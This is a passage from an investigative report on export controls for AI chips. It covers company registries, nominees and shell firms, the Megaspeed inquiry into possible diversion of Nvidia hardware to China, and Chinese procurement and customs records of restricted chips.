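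| Hong Kong: Companies Registry | For a fee, annual returns with the directors, company secretary and, for private companies, shareholders | The people who control the company, in a register that the company itself keeps |
| Mainland China: National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System | Free of charge, the legal representative, business scope, registered capital and many shareholders | Beneficial owners, whom companies have had to report since November 2024 |

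These records are good enough to catch careless lies. If a customer in Kuala Lumpur declares that it has no parent, the seller can search the Malaysian registry for a few dollars. If the registry shows that a company in Shenzhen owns all the customer's shares, the declaration is false or out of date.

Since the end of 2020, BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export controls, so a customer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Hong Kong needs a licence for AI chips. A seller who finds an entry for a Hong Kong company at the top of the ownership chain doesn't have to trace it to the mainland to know that the headquarters test applies. If the Hong Kong company is only an intermediate holding company, the seller has to keep looking.

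Registry entries can be out of date by the time of a chip sale. A private company in Hong Kong reports its shareholders in its annual return, and a transfer of existing shares may not appear until the next one, so an extract can be nearly a year old. For unlisted Chinese companies limited by shares, the national system shows the founders but not those who later bought their shares. A seller should also ask the customer for its current share register and compare it with the public entry. A difference may only mean that somebody sold shares in the meantime, but the customer should be able to produce the transfer documents.

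Registrars can fine a company for a false or late filing, and officials can check the beneficial owner a company reported against bank records. An American seller can do neither, so it has to work from the names of the legal owners and ask the customer who the beneficial owners are.

### Nominees and offshore holding companies

In the invented order from Malaysia, a Singapore holding company owned 40 percent of the buyer. Suppose the Singapore registry lists a British Virgin Islands company as the holding company's only shareholder. A search in the British Virgin Islands registry will normally confirm that the company exists and give the names of its registered agent and directors, but not its shareholders. After two cheap searches, the seller has no more public records to check and still doesn't know who ultimately owns 40 percent of its customer.

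The structure may be innocent. Investors from several countries often pool their money in such a company because they know the jurisdiction's law and pay no tax there. The seller can ask for a shareholder list certified by the registered agent. The list is better evidence than the customer's own chart, because the agent must by law identify its clients and could lose its licence for lying. However, the agent may know only what its client has said, and the shareholder it names may be another company.

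A nominee legally owns shares but is bound by a private contract to vote as someone else directs and to hand over the profits. The registry correctly lists the nominee as the legal owner, so the trail seems complete. Nominees are one reason a company's ultimate ownership can remain in dispute even in a country with a well-run registry, as it has with the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed.

Many nominee directors serve legitimate companies. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, so foreign businesses commonly pay a local resident to fill the post. Singapore now marks nominees in its public records, but only if the company has declared them. An honest company may therefore carry the mark, and a front company can avoid it by concealing its nominee.

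A seller can still look for signs of an undeclared nominee, such as a director who holds the same post at hundreds of unrelated companies, or a 24-year-old with no business record who owns all of a company ordering $100 million of servers. These signs don't show who is behind the company, so the seller should also ask who paid for the shares or lent the company its funds, since that is often the real owner.

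The Entity List also includes some addresses without naming the companies there, often because corporate service providers at those addresses have handled a lot of diverted goods. The Affiliates Rule does not automatically extend to subsidiaries of an unnamed company at such an address. BIS reasons in the Federal Register that a parent's use of a particular service provider may not make a subsidiary elsewhere equally risky. The seller must still find out who the parent is.

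### Getting access to Chinese records

Tracing a Chinese owner was fairly easy until the early 2020s. Anyone could look up a company in the national company registry, and commercial databases such as Qichacha and Tianyancha combined its entries with court cases, patents and links between shareholders. A researcher in Washington could follow a chain of owners through several provinces in an afternoon.

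In about 2022, users abroad began to lose access to Chinese business records. Some databases blocked foreign internet addresses or required a Chinese telephone number to register. In 2023, foreign clients of Wind, a financial data company in Shanghai, reported that they could no longer get some of its corporate data. The national system stayed free, but it was often slow or impossible to reach from outside China.

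Investigating in person in China also became riskier. In March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that does background checks on companies, and detained five Chinese employees. China released them two years later. A revised counter-espionage law took effect in July 2023 and widened the definition of spying to cover more kinds of documents and data "related to national security". Investigators cannot easily tell which enquiries about a chip buyer the authorities would treat as a security matter, although the law did not make looking up a shareholder illegal.

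A seller can ask a Chinese customer or parent company for its registry extract, but should have a Chinese law firm confirm it, because the customer could have altered it. Each company has an 18-character identification number, which helps to distinguish businesses with similar names.

It is sometimes easier to start with likely parent companies and look for the customer among their subsidiaries. Publicly listed Chinese companies name their main subsidiaries in annual reports, which remain widely available abroad. A seller could search these reports for the customer's name to find a connection like the one between Hong Kong and Shenzhen in the Houston case. This works poorly for privately owned groups and for subsidiaries too small to appear in a report. The seller also has to guess which parents to search and use Chinese names, since one English name can correspond to several Chinese ones.

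### How easily people can form anonymous companies

How well ownership searches can catch a determined buyer depends partly on how hard it is to set up a company without revealing who owns it. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted a company and preferred to keep their identity private. International standards required the firms to identify the real owner.

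The researchers randomly varied the emails. The customer either came from a country with little corruption, worked in government procurement in a country known for bribery, or had connections that suggested terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international standards, and some offered extra money to avoid them. The researchers recorded whether each firm replied and which identity documents it requested, but did not go on to form the companies.

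The firms did not ask for proper identification in 48 percent of their replies, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents. A customer who wants anonymity needs only one firm that doesn't ask. If each reply has a 22 percent chance of coming from such a firm, a customer who receives ten replies has about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. This probably overstates how easy the process would be, because it treats the replies as independent and assumes that no firm asks for documents later.

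Firms in places usually called tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. A seller should therefore check a shareholder company from Delaware as carefully as one from the Cayman Islands. Mentioning the standards did not make firms more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were more cautious with the customer who seemed to have terrorist connections, but some still offered him a company.

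The experiment took place more than a decade ago, and several governments have tightened their rules since. Hong Kong began licensing company-formation firms in 2018, and Singapore strengthened its supervision of them in 2025. A similar test today might well find fewer lax firms in those two places. A company also needs a bank account before it can pay for servers, and the bank should make its own checks. These tougher rules make it more likely that someone, usually a bank, a service provider or an official, knows who the owner is, but they will not normally tell an American chip seller.

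In March 2025, the US Treasury dropped its requirement that companies formed in the United States report their beneficial owners to the government. The Affiliates Rule also doesn't cover American companies, even those wholly owned by listed companies. If a buyer uses a company in Florida or California, as prosecutors allege in the Janford and ALX cases, its supplier may find less about the company's owners in the state registry than it would in Singapore's.

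## Megaspeed: trade data, ownership and a two-year investigation

Anyone could have used the public registry, for a small fee, to trace Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, to a Chinese gaming business. Megaspeed later became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether some of its chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and by late November 2026 nobody had reported a charge against it.

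Megaspeed faces three accusations that differ in law, though people often confuse them. If Megaspeed secretly has a parent company in China, suppliers have needed a licence to provide it with AI chips since November 2023. If it has no Chinese parent but rents computing power to Chinese companies, that was generally lawful until BIS changed the rules in November 2026. If it sent advanced AI chips to China without a licence, that was illegal whoever owned it.

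### The trail of owners

The company registered in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. In March 2023, five months after the chip controls began, it took the name Megaspeed and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Thairath Online, retelling a Bloomberg investigation, says the seller was the Chinese gaming company 7Road Holdings and the buyer was a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, her company sold Megaspeed to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

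The Chinese origin is well documented, but some descriptions of it are more careful than others. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* calls 7Road a gaming and cloud computing company with ties to state-backed investors. A later letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) called it "Chinese government-owned". A company can have government shareholders without being government-owned, and 7Road had already sold its Singapore business by the time of the letter.

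In the registry, Megaspeed's ownership chain now ends with Tan, a man from Singapore, and the company has no Chinese parent. Nvidia took the same view in its reply to the New York Times in October 2025. According to 自由財經's *供應610億輝達晶片給中企白手套現蹤*, Nvidia's compliance team had found that Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated by a company headquartered outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. But the registry entries would look the same if Tan were a nominee.

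The headquarters test came into force on 17 November 2023, the same month as the sale to Swiftdata. That may be a coincidence, but the founder had apparently given up all her shares when her company was about to buy billions of dollars of hardware. A supplier had reason to ask what Tan paid for the shares and where he got the money. Thairath Online reported that Megaspeed itself held only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. That would not have paid for the 27 servers in the Earthmade case.

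The list of directors did not reliably show who ran the company. Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, and Tan is now the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. But The Straits Times reports that Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes Huang as chief executive, chairperson and a key controller at the time of the police investigation that began in February 2025. After police assessed that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, she received a stern warning and a ban on re-entering Singapore.

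A chief executive doesn't have to sit on the board, so her absence from the list of directors isn't suspicious in itself. Her control is harder to explain, because her company had sold its shares more than a year earlier. A nominee arrangement is one possible explanation.

Nvidia could have noticed this without searching any records. In June 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, entertained several major Asian customers at a bar in Taipei, where Alice Huang, who is not related to him, stood next to him. *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), a New York Times investigation reposted by World Trade Scanner, describes the scene and calls her a Megaspeed executive, although she had stopped being a director seven months earlier.

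C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, returned to the ownership question in September 2026. Using corporate data, it concluded that Megaspeed has a "web of ultimate beneficial owners that may have ties" to China. This claim is cautious, and even confirmed ties would not establish ownership. Tan, for example, has a tie to China simply by living in Shanghai, according to the New York Times account relayed by 自由財經. To show that Megaspeed failed the headquarters test, an investigator would need evidence of a company above Swiftdata, such as a nominee agreement or a record of who paid for the shares.

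Visits to the registered addresses added detail but little proof. New York Times reporters found a nearly empty office in Singapore and a run-down shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur. In November 2026, The Straits Times went to the address that Swiftdata had registered in April and found an interior design firm. Swiftdata then moved its registration to Megaspeed's office, where staff or guards have turned journalists away. A holding company needs no staff and few cloud companies keep servers in an office, so an honest group could look much like this. The address change came long after the chip purchases, too late to help a seller.

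### Who paid for the machines

Since Megaspeed had so little cash, somebody else must have financed its purchases. Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, alleges that Alibaba secretly did so through shell companies. According to Benzinga, Culper says Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million to $3 billion in one year, including $2.9 billion in "refundable deposits" from unnamed sources. If those figures are right, the deposits account for nearly all of the growth, but the figures don't show who made them.

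Reuters later obtained internal documents that name one large depositor, and Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* retells its findings. The documents cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. One entry lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, for 615 computing systems. Another lists a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power.

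These sums work out to about $3.45 million per system in both cases. If the second figure is what the machines cost, the deposit was large enough to buy all the hardware it covered. The customer would then have carried most of the financial risk that a data-centre company normally takes when it buys servers and hopes to rent them out.

That makes Alibaba a very important customer but not an owner. The headquarters test applies to the buyer and its ultimate parent, so the source of a deposit doesn't change the result. The same 440 systems would have needed a licence if Apex had bought them, because its parent is Chinese. They needed none if Megaspeed bought them, kept them in Malaysia and rented Apex time on them, provided Megaspeed had no Chinese parent and the supplier knew of no forbidden use.

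The legality of the arrangement therefore depends on whether the rental was real. Investigators would want to know who holds title to the machines, who may move them, and what happens to the deposit when the agreement ends. If Apex could order Megaspeed to ship the systems elsewhere, officials might argue that Apex had in effect bought them. If Apex could only log in to them, the arrangement was the kind of rental that BIS had long left outside its rules.

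The Reuters documents do not identify the final users or show whether Chinese companies connected remotely, and they do not show hardware reaching China. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. Other evidence of renting is indirect. New York Times reporters traced chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that seemed to be serving Chinese customers remotely, which is not necessarily illegal.

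The $13.3 billion in approvals includes customer deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as equipment orders, so it is not the total value of chips bought. The same servers could be counted twice, once when a customer put down a deposit and again when Megaspeed ordered the hardware. Reporters used customs records to find out what arrived.

### Adding up the imports

The New York Times used data from ImportGenius, a company that sells shipping records, and found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia technology. Most of it came from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions for supplying technology to China's military. Megaspeed's purchases from that branch were not in themselves a violation. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden White House, told the newspaper that possible ties to sanctioned entities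 were among "many red flags" that Nvidia's executives should have weighed.

Two months later, Bloomberg published a much larger figure. According to Crypto News Navigator, Bloomberg counted about 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from another data seller, Big Trade Data. The Straits Times gives their value as at least $4.6 billion. The addition of a second country probably explains part of the difference from the New York Times figure.

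A customs entry typically gives an importer's name, a description of the goods and a declared value. To total thousands of entries, a researcher has to decide which importers belong to Megaspeed and which descriptions refer to AI chips. Bloomberg counted imports by Megaspeed's affiliates, so its total depends on its ownership chart. The total would be too low if the chart left out a subsidiary, such as Speedmatrix in Malaysia, and too high if it included an unrelated company with a similar name.

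The price per chip is a rough check on Bloomberg's figures. At $4.6 billion for 136,000 chips, the average is about $34,000. The H100 servers in the Earthmade case, an unrelated source, work out at about $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. The two prices are close, so Bloomberg's chip count and total value are at least compatible.

Double counting is a more serious risk. If Megaspeed imported a server into Malaysia and later moved it to Indonesia, both countries' records would include it. A researcher can remove duplicates by matching dates, descriptions and quantities, but this gets harder when a shipper splits a consignment or describes it differently the second time. Totals can also be too low, because some shipments never appear in commercial data.

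Accounts differ on when the count of Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in imports begins. The Straits Times says Bloomberg counted from Megaspeed's founding in 2023, while C4ADS gives the period as 2022 to 2025. C4ADS credits the same total to Bloomberg and the New York Times, so the earlier date seems to add no imports. C4ADS may have rounded back to the start of the export controls in October 2022, or treated Megaspeed and 7Road International as one company. Treating them as one would be legally correct, since the 2023 change was a renaming. The registry dates the company from 2015, so "founding in 2023" is imprecise.

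BIS advises sellers to check whether a customer was formed after October 2022. Megaspeed would pass, because the company was seven years old when the controls began. A seller would have had to look at the changes of name and owner to see that the business was new.

Most of the purchases were made within about six weeks in the spring of 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator. Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May that year, so an honest buyer also had good reason to hurry. But a buyer needs enough data centre capacity to run chips that arrive that quickly. If they were all in eight-chip servers and half were Blackwell models, 136,000 of them would draw about 210 megawatts before cooling, at the power ratings used for the Super Micro case. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that American officials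 noticed a gap between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its known data centres.

### What Nvidia's visits found

Nvidia visited the data centres to check the servers and has repeatedly said that it found no evidence of diversion, but the number of chips it saw does not match the customs records. Bloomberg's sources said Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw, according to a summary on Ben's Bites. Crypto News Navigator adds that Nvidia saw few Blackwell chips on its visits, although these made up more than half of the imports.

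A gap this large can have several causes. Nvidia may have visited before Megaspeed installed the newest machines, or may not have seen every site. Some servers were apparently still sealed in shipping crates, which Tom's Hardware takes as a sign of possible plans to send them elsewhere, but they could equally have been waiting for a data hall to open. Double counting in the customs data would also widen the gap. Another possibility is that the chips had left.

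To choose between these explanations, Nvidia would need to match serial numbers and inspect all the sites within a few days of each other, so that nobody could show it the same machines twice.

According to Crypto News Navigator, reporters also found a company in China that used Megaspeed's branding and claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia. It advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia chips. The advertisements are evidence that somebody in Shanghai expected to have such chips, but they do not connect those chips to Megaspeed's imports. The branding is a better link, but the company might have copied it, and a shared brand would not prove that anyone moved servers from Malaysia to Shanghai.

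Of the accusations against Megaspeed, physical diversion of chips to China has the weakest public evidence and the most serious consequences. The missing chips make it plausible, but nobody has published a serial number, shipping record or photograph that places a Megaspeed server in China. Malaysia's trade ministry said in late 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations and would welcome credible information. American investigators may know much more, because they can obtain bank records and messages that reporters cannot.

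Megaspeed said on 12 November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to make a complete inventory of its chips and independently verify its compliance. A published list of serial numbers and locations would do much to answer the accusation if an outsider could check it. But Tom's Hardware reports that Bain Capital's data-centre unit has removed Megaspeed as a tenant, so the servers may soon have to move, and an inventory made before a move is weak evidence of where the machines go afterwards.

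### The official inquiry

The Commerce and Justice departments published a joint account of their investigation on 16 November 2026. The table lists the official steps alongside the information that was public at the time.

| Date | Registry filings and published research | Governments and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7Road International becomes Megaspeed and changes owner | |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata acquires Megaspeed; Alice Huang stops being a director | Nvidia makes Megaspeed a cloud partner |
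| 2024 | | Commerce opens an inquiry |
| February 2025 | | Singapore's police and customs service open their own |
| May 2025 | | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales |
| June 2025 | | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents visit Megaspeed in Singapore |
| October 2025 | The New York Times reports nearly $2 billion of purchases | |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg reports $4.6 billion of imports | |
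| September 2026 | C4ADS publishes its ownership findings | |
| November 2026 | | Joint statement on the 16th; Entity List addition on the 23rd |

Officials began investigating Megaspeed well before the reporters published. They say their own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, but they don't say what the activity was. By the time Commerce asked Nvidia for its records, Megaspeed had probably received most of the chips it would ever buy.

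The end-use check took place on 24 June 2025. *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread That Could Unravel Much* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, places it at a Megaspeed facility in Singapore and says Alice Huang was there. The agents interviewed her. However, the customs records are for Malaysia and Indonesia, so most of the servers should have been in those two countries. A visit to Singapore could test what the managers said but could hardly account for 136,000 chips. The joint statement does not give the result of the check.

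Nvidia made its "no sell" decision within weeks of the government's request for records. It is unclear whether Nvidia found something in its own files or simply became cautious about a customer under investigation. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months before it told the New York Times, in October 2025, that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. The two positions are compatible, but a reader of that reply would not have guessed that the sales had stopped.

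It is also unclear how well the decision worked. Nvidia reaches most customers through server makers and distributors, so an internal Nvidia list stops a sale only if those companies know about it. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, says Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards. In RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), he asks whether the list covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. But Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed stopped all Nvidia purchases by mid-2025 and gave up plans to buy another $3.2 billion of systems. Customs entries for the second half of 2025 could help resolve this, though servers ordered before June might have arrived during that period.

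Singapore's inquiry, like its fraud case over sales by Dell and Super Micro, concerns possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Police and prosecutors concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence involving those declarations. They said they had received limited information from the United States and other countries. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six individuals, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Singapore can easily look up its own companies, but it needs evidence from Malaysia and Indonesia to learn where the servers went and from the United States to learn what the sellers were told.

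The American inquiry may also have been interrupted. RedState, citing the New York Times, says the Justice Department asked Commerce's agents to pause their work at some point after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted them in August 2025. Commerce maintains that its agents followed procedure. The joint statement says only that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June visit, and announces no charges.

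### What the Entity List addition means

On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List. Five belong to Megaspeed's group in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The others are its parent, Swiftdata, and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, which had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing goods, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. It will review licence applications for them under a presumption of denial.

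BIS can meet that standard without showing that diversion has happened, because the words "or becoming" cover a company that has so far done nothing wrong. The published rule names no shipment, recipient or chip model. The listing shows that officials from several departments thought the risk was high enough to act on, but not which of the three accusations they believed. Apex's inclusion could reflect concern about renting, diversion or both.

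Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Megaspeed did not immediately comment on its own listing. A week earlier it had said it conducts lawful business and complies with American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*.

The decision had supports, but the delay drew just as much criticism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months and that the decision lay with Commerce. BIS did not explain why it waited seventeen months after the June 2025 visit. Investigators sometimes wait to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of the American interest since at least that visit, and the New York Times had published the suspicion.

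McGuire also doubted that the listing would do much, because BIS left out a footnote, used for some Chinese companies, that extends the restrictions to foreign-made goods containing or using American technology. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. BIS rejected his reading, and its spokesman told Gulf News (*Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*) that sending any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely agrees with BIS, because a separate rule already covers such chips worldwide. The article describes a possible gap for weaker processors and networking equipment.

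The listing does not directly affect the chips Megaspeed already has. But Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to provide space or services to the seven companies. If operators follow that advice, Megaspeed will have to move or switch off many servers. Officials who want to know where the chips are would do well to count them before that happens.

### What Congress heard in December

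Jensen Huang answered questions from House committee leaders in private for nearly twelve hours on 1 December 2026. Accounts of his main concession differ. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) quotes no transcript but reports the account of Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat present. Meeks said Huang accepted that some American AI chips had reached China but did not specifically say he believed they were Nvidia's. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*, carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Huang said Nvidia's chips had been diverted. Lawmakers plan to release the transcript, which should settle the point. Huang does not say in either account that the chips came from Megaspeed.

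At a public Senate hearing two days later, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and wanted to "get to the bottom of this". Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that he also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying. In the opening statements published in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), she disputed his claim to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips and said some were "reportedly" turning up in Shanghai. She relied on press reports and offered no new evidence.

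Huang's statements concern what he believed, but awareness of a high probability also counts as knowledge under export law. His answer about when he learned of the investigations may therefore matter more than his denials. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". Most of the purchases came in the spring of 2025. If his recollection is right, he knew that officials suspected this customer before most of the chips shipped. That doesn't prove he knew of any diversion, but the investigations were a much stronger warning than a sparse website or a recent change of owner.

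The lawmakers also tried to find out who at Nvidia had been responsible for checking. Huang pointed to Teter, who oversees the company's legal, lobbying and compliance work. Teter appeared on 2 December, and Meeks paraphrased his answer as "it really wasn't him", according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. Meeks concluded that nobody had really been in charge of export compliance. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman, said Teter gave detailed answers about customers and their ties to the Chinese government, but compared Nvidia's controls to those of a video game chip maker.

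Teter's testimony is also relevant to the "no sell" list. According to a committee summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, he may not have told Nvidia's customers in Southeast Asia about an October 2025 decision to block sales. Distributors who didn't know about the block would have had no reason to follow it. The summary also says that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had given Teter permission to talk to the officials investigating Megaspeed. The officials told Teter it would be "highly unusual" to share details of an open case.

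Mast had asked BIS for the results of its end-use checks on AI chips and servers across Asia, including any checks it cancelled. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to testify on 10 December, but The Korea Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer faces Congress after CEO shifts scrutiny onto him* (2026) reports that his appearance would be rescheduled.

Nvidia has meanwhile appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence to lead and work with the team that vets sales. These posts address the complaint that nobody was in charge. Its board has also formed a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, which could help when a customer is close to the chief executive, provided that staff can report to it without going through him.

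The new intelligence post could be useful if it leads Nvidia to ask different questions about ownership. Nobody has shown that the compliance team misread the registry in Megaspeed's case, and the registry seems to have listed the legal owners correctly. The difficult questions were who financed the company, who really ran it and who would use the machines. Nvidia was in a good position to ask them because Megaspeed badly wanted its chips.

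Huang also told senators about Fleet Intelligence, a new technology meant to help detect smuggled chips. If it can reliably report which chips are running and where, Nvidia could compare that list with its sales records without sending anyone to Malaysia. The list would not include chips in crates or machines whose operator had switched off the reporting, so Nvidia would still have to send someone to look for those.

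## Chinese buyers: procurement notices, shipment data and licensed sales

An investigator looking for diverted chips can also start with the user and trace them back to the seller. Chinese public institutions publish notices for much of what they buy, and some list Nvidia chips that need an American export licence. In *Covert Compute*, published in September 2026, C4ADS combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and the corporate records it used to examine Megaspeed. It counted at least 56 restricted chips bought by universities and research institutions, and 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and mainland China.

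Starting with the user helps because a university writes a tender to get the right equipment from Chinese bidders, so it has little reason to name a chip it doesn't want. A front company's end-user certification is weaker evidence because the company writes it to satisfy an American seller.

### Four A100 chips for a state institute

A Chinese institution normally publishes a tender describing the equipment, and later an award naming the supplier and price. The award is stronger evidence than the tender because Chinese law requires procurement agencies to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. A record of the buyer's inspection on delivery would be much stronger evidence, but institutions often don't publish one.

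C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and values the 56 chips at 11,942,350 yuan, or about $1.7 million. Buyers often included the chips in large orders with many products and vendors, so researchers have to read the equipment lists, not just the titles. For a similar investigation with the New York Times in 2024, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and servers that would contain them.

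The clearest contract in the C4ADS fact sheet is for four A100 chips. The buyer was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute under the industry ministry, which said it wanted them for a communications management platform. The contract dates from well after October 2022, when the A100 began to need a licence for China. Corporate records indicated that the supplier, Unigroup Guoxin, was a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology conglomerate with links to the state. C4ADS also found that Unigroup Guoxin was not an authorised Nvidia distributor on 24 June 2026.

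The evidence doesn't show where Unigroup Guoxin got the chips. It could have bought them from a smuggler, or from a Chinese data centre that imported them lawfully before October 2022. Reselling old stock within China might still have needed a licence, but it would not be evidence that chips are being smuggled through Southeast Asia today. The distributor check is also weak evidence of the chips' origin, because unauthorised dealers resell electronics in most countries and C4ADS made the check at least five months after the contract. The fact sheet includes no reply from the institute or the supplier.

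The other three examples in the fact sheet are weaker. The first is a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards, which had not led to an award. The second is a contract that lists controlled networking equipment but no restricted processor, and the third is for a facial recognition server whose model isn't stated. C4ADS offers the underlying documents for most of these on request, so other researchers can check its reading.

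Prices provide a rough test of whether such notices describe real chips. The 56 chips averaged about 213,000 yuan each. In other notices that The Straits Times describes, buyers paid 80,800 to 86,000 yuan for each A100 and 256,600 yuan for each H100. These prices suggest that C4ADS's total includes many newer chips, or that some of the values also cover other equipment. A price far below the usual range could indicate a counterfeit, but a normal price doesn't rule one out, and only inspecting the hardware would confirm that the chips are real.

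### Fifty shipments to Hong Kong and China

Customs data can show that goods moved, which procurement notices cannot. The 50 shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025 and were worth about $13.4 million. At about $35,000 per chip, the price in the Earthmade case, that sum would buy roughly 380 chips.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, some chips first travelled from Taiwan to Vietnam. That leg looks ordinary because Vietnam has chip-testing facilities. Some of the chips then went on to Hong Kong, where two importers, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, dominated the trade. Profit New handled $8.7 million of chips in a single day in March 2025. Tom's Hardware reports no response from either company.

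Customs data rarely includes serial numbers, so a researcher has to connect the two legs by matching entries, as with Megaspeed's imports. If 100 chips enter Vietnam in one week and 100 of the same model leave for Hong Kong the next, they are probably the same chips, but if 300 enter and 40 leave, the match is much less certain. The researcher can then look up the importer in Hong Kong's registry, though that company may not be the final user.

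Some of the most valuable entries lacked a weight, insurance cost or freight cost, and some declared suspiciously round values. The missing figures could mean that somebody invented the paperwork, or they could come from the company selling the data, since commercial customs records are often incomplete. A researcher can compare these entries with others from the same port and month. If the others are complete, the data company is a less likely cause.

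The description of the goods can also leave their legal status unclear. The models in the data include the A100, the H100 and the AD102 processor. Nvidia uses the AD102 in several products, including a gaming card designed to stay within the limits for China. An entry that lists only "AD102" therefore doesn't show whether the finished product needed a licence.

Sending A100 and H100 chips from Vietnam to Hong Kong requires a licence, just as sending them to mainland China does, so Tom's Hardware is misleading when it calls the Southeast Asian route "technically legal" for these chips. Export licences are usually confidential, so C4ADS could not rule one out from trade data. But BIS normally refuses licences for such shipments, so a violation is more likely if the descriptions are accurate.

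C4ADS sees "a consistent pattern of chip movement" in the 50 shipments, but a single day may account for most of their value. If the total includes Profit New's $8.7 million, that amount is about 65 percent of it, and everything else over three years was worth less than $5 million.

### Why the totals are a floor

C4ADS believes its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it searched about six months of government records and counted only chips that documents named explicitly. The databases are also incomplete. Taipei Times (2024) reported that Reuters had found restricted chips in a dozen Chinese tenders in 2024, in databases that covered only a fraction of state purchases. Private companies, which buy many more AI chips than universities do, generally don't have to publish tenders. In trade data, a search for Nvidia models will miss a server that a smuggler has described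 as a computer part.

The count is a floor only for purchases that went through. It is too high for any contract where the supplier failed to deliver or delivered something else.

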